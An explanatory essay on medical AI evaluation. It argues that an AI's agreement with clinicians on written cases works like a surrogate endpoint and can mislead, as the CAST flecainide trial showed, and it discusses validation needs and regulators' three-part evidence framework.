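A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping properly. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. One such drug was flecainide, which Utah's AI office has proposed removing from the list of drugs Doctronic can renew.

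The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this idea in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats received flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and another 743 received a placebo. The organisers stopped this comparison early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die. They were also 3.6 times as likely to die from an abnormal rhythm.

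*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors wanted, but also caused fatal rhythms. A continuation of the trial with a third drug ended in 1992, again because more patients died or had cardiac arrests. Before 1989, an AI that recommended flecainide to such patients would probably have agreed with many cardiologists, and a panel of them might have rated the advice as safe.

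People can draw too much from this trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied its result too broadly, to many heart patients unlike those in the trial. The trial also doesn't show that every surrogate is misleading, since lowering blood pressure does prevent strokes. Philosophers usually treat the case as showing that trials are more reliable than reasoning about how the body works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a different reading by Holman, who puts much of the blame on drug companies' financial influence over the research. Developers' influence is also relevant to medical AI, since they often choose the test cases and write the rules for what counts as a match.

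### Is agreement a surrogate?

Developers use agreement on written cases the way researchers use a surrogate endpoint, to predict an outcome they haven't measured, and it can fail for the same reason. It isn't technically a surrogate endpoint, because researchers measure a surrogate in the patients they are treating, while an agreement score describes the software before anyone has used it.

In heart patients, frequent extra beats were associated with a higher risk of death. The mistake was to assume that reducing the extra beats would lower the risk. Similarly, models that agree more with doctors may tend to be safer, because more capable models do better on both agreement and safety. Even if studies confirmed this pattern, a developer could still raise one model's agreement score in a way that makes it more dangerous, for example by tuning it to approve more renewals.

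Statisticians usually validate a surrogate by comparing many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve patients' outcomes more. To validate agreement with clinicians in the same way, researchers would need an agreement score and a measured rate of harm for each of a range of systems. They would also need to check whether changes that raise a system's score lower its rate of harm. The result would apply only to similar uses. A link between agreement and safety in prescription renewals would be little evidence that the same link holds for patients with new symptoms.

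This evidence doesn't exist yet. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025, which found only 19 randomised trials using real-world data. Detecting a change in rare harms can take a trial of more than 100,000 patients, so testing 20 systems could take two million patients.

Researchers could start with an outcome more common than death, such as a blood clot. With patients' permission, they could link chatbot conversations to hospital records, find everyone who turned out to have a clot, and check whether the chatbot had told them to get help that day. If systems with higher agreement scores sent more of these patients to hospital, without sending many more people who had only strained a muscle, that would support using agreement as evidence of safety. Sivanathan and colleagues ask for similar evidence, which they call "predictive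 validity", before anyone relies on simulated patients.

Researchers would also need a standard way to measure agreement. A blood pressure reading means much the same thing in every clinic, but an agreement rate depends on which cases are counted and how closely the answers must match. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases where the system's confidence was above a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the others. This is encouraging if the system will hand over the cases it is unsure about, but 96.3% would overstate agreement for a system that answered every patient.

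### How regulators divide up the evidence

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2017 guidance on evaluating medical software separates three things that a figure for agreement with experts tends to combine. Clinical association means the software's output is linked to the patient's actual condition. Technical performance means the software accurately and reliably turns its inputs into the intended output. Clinical performance means the output achieves its purpose when the intended users rely on it for the intended patients.

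Suppose a tool tells people with sore calves how soon to seek care. Its developers could establish the clinical association by showing that the signs that prompt its "scan today" advice are associated with blood clots. They could test technical performance by checking that the tool gives the right advice from a complete description and doesn't change it when someone rewords the message. To test clinical performance, they would have to give the tool to people with sore calves and find out whether those with clots got a scan in time.

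An agreement study on written cases mostly measures technical performance, with doctors' opinions as the standard. If the cases come from typical users and the study checks the AI's answers against later scans, it can also give some evidence of clinical performance. The guidance doesn't require a randomised trial for every product, and it accepts measures such as sensitivity and specificity. A developer could therefore meet the guidance without counting how many patients were harmed, particularly if the tool only gives information to a doctor.

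The same three questions help explain what went wrong with the heart drugs. Extra heartbeats were linked to sudden death, and the drugs reliably suppressed those beats. Only a trial that counted deaths could show that patients who took the drugs were worse off.

The guidance is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because it depends on the developer having said what the software is for and who will use it. A developer can test a tool for sore calves on people with sore calves. But a pregnant woman, a nurse or a worried parent might ask ChatGPT about a sore calf, and good results with one don't show how well it serves the others.
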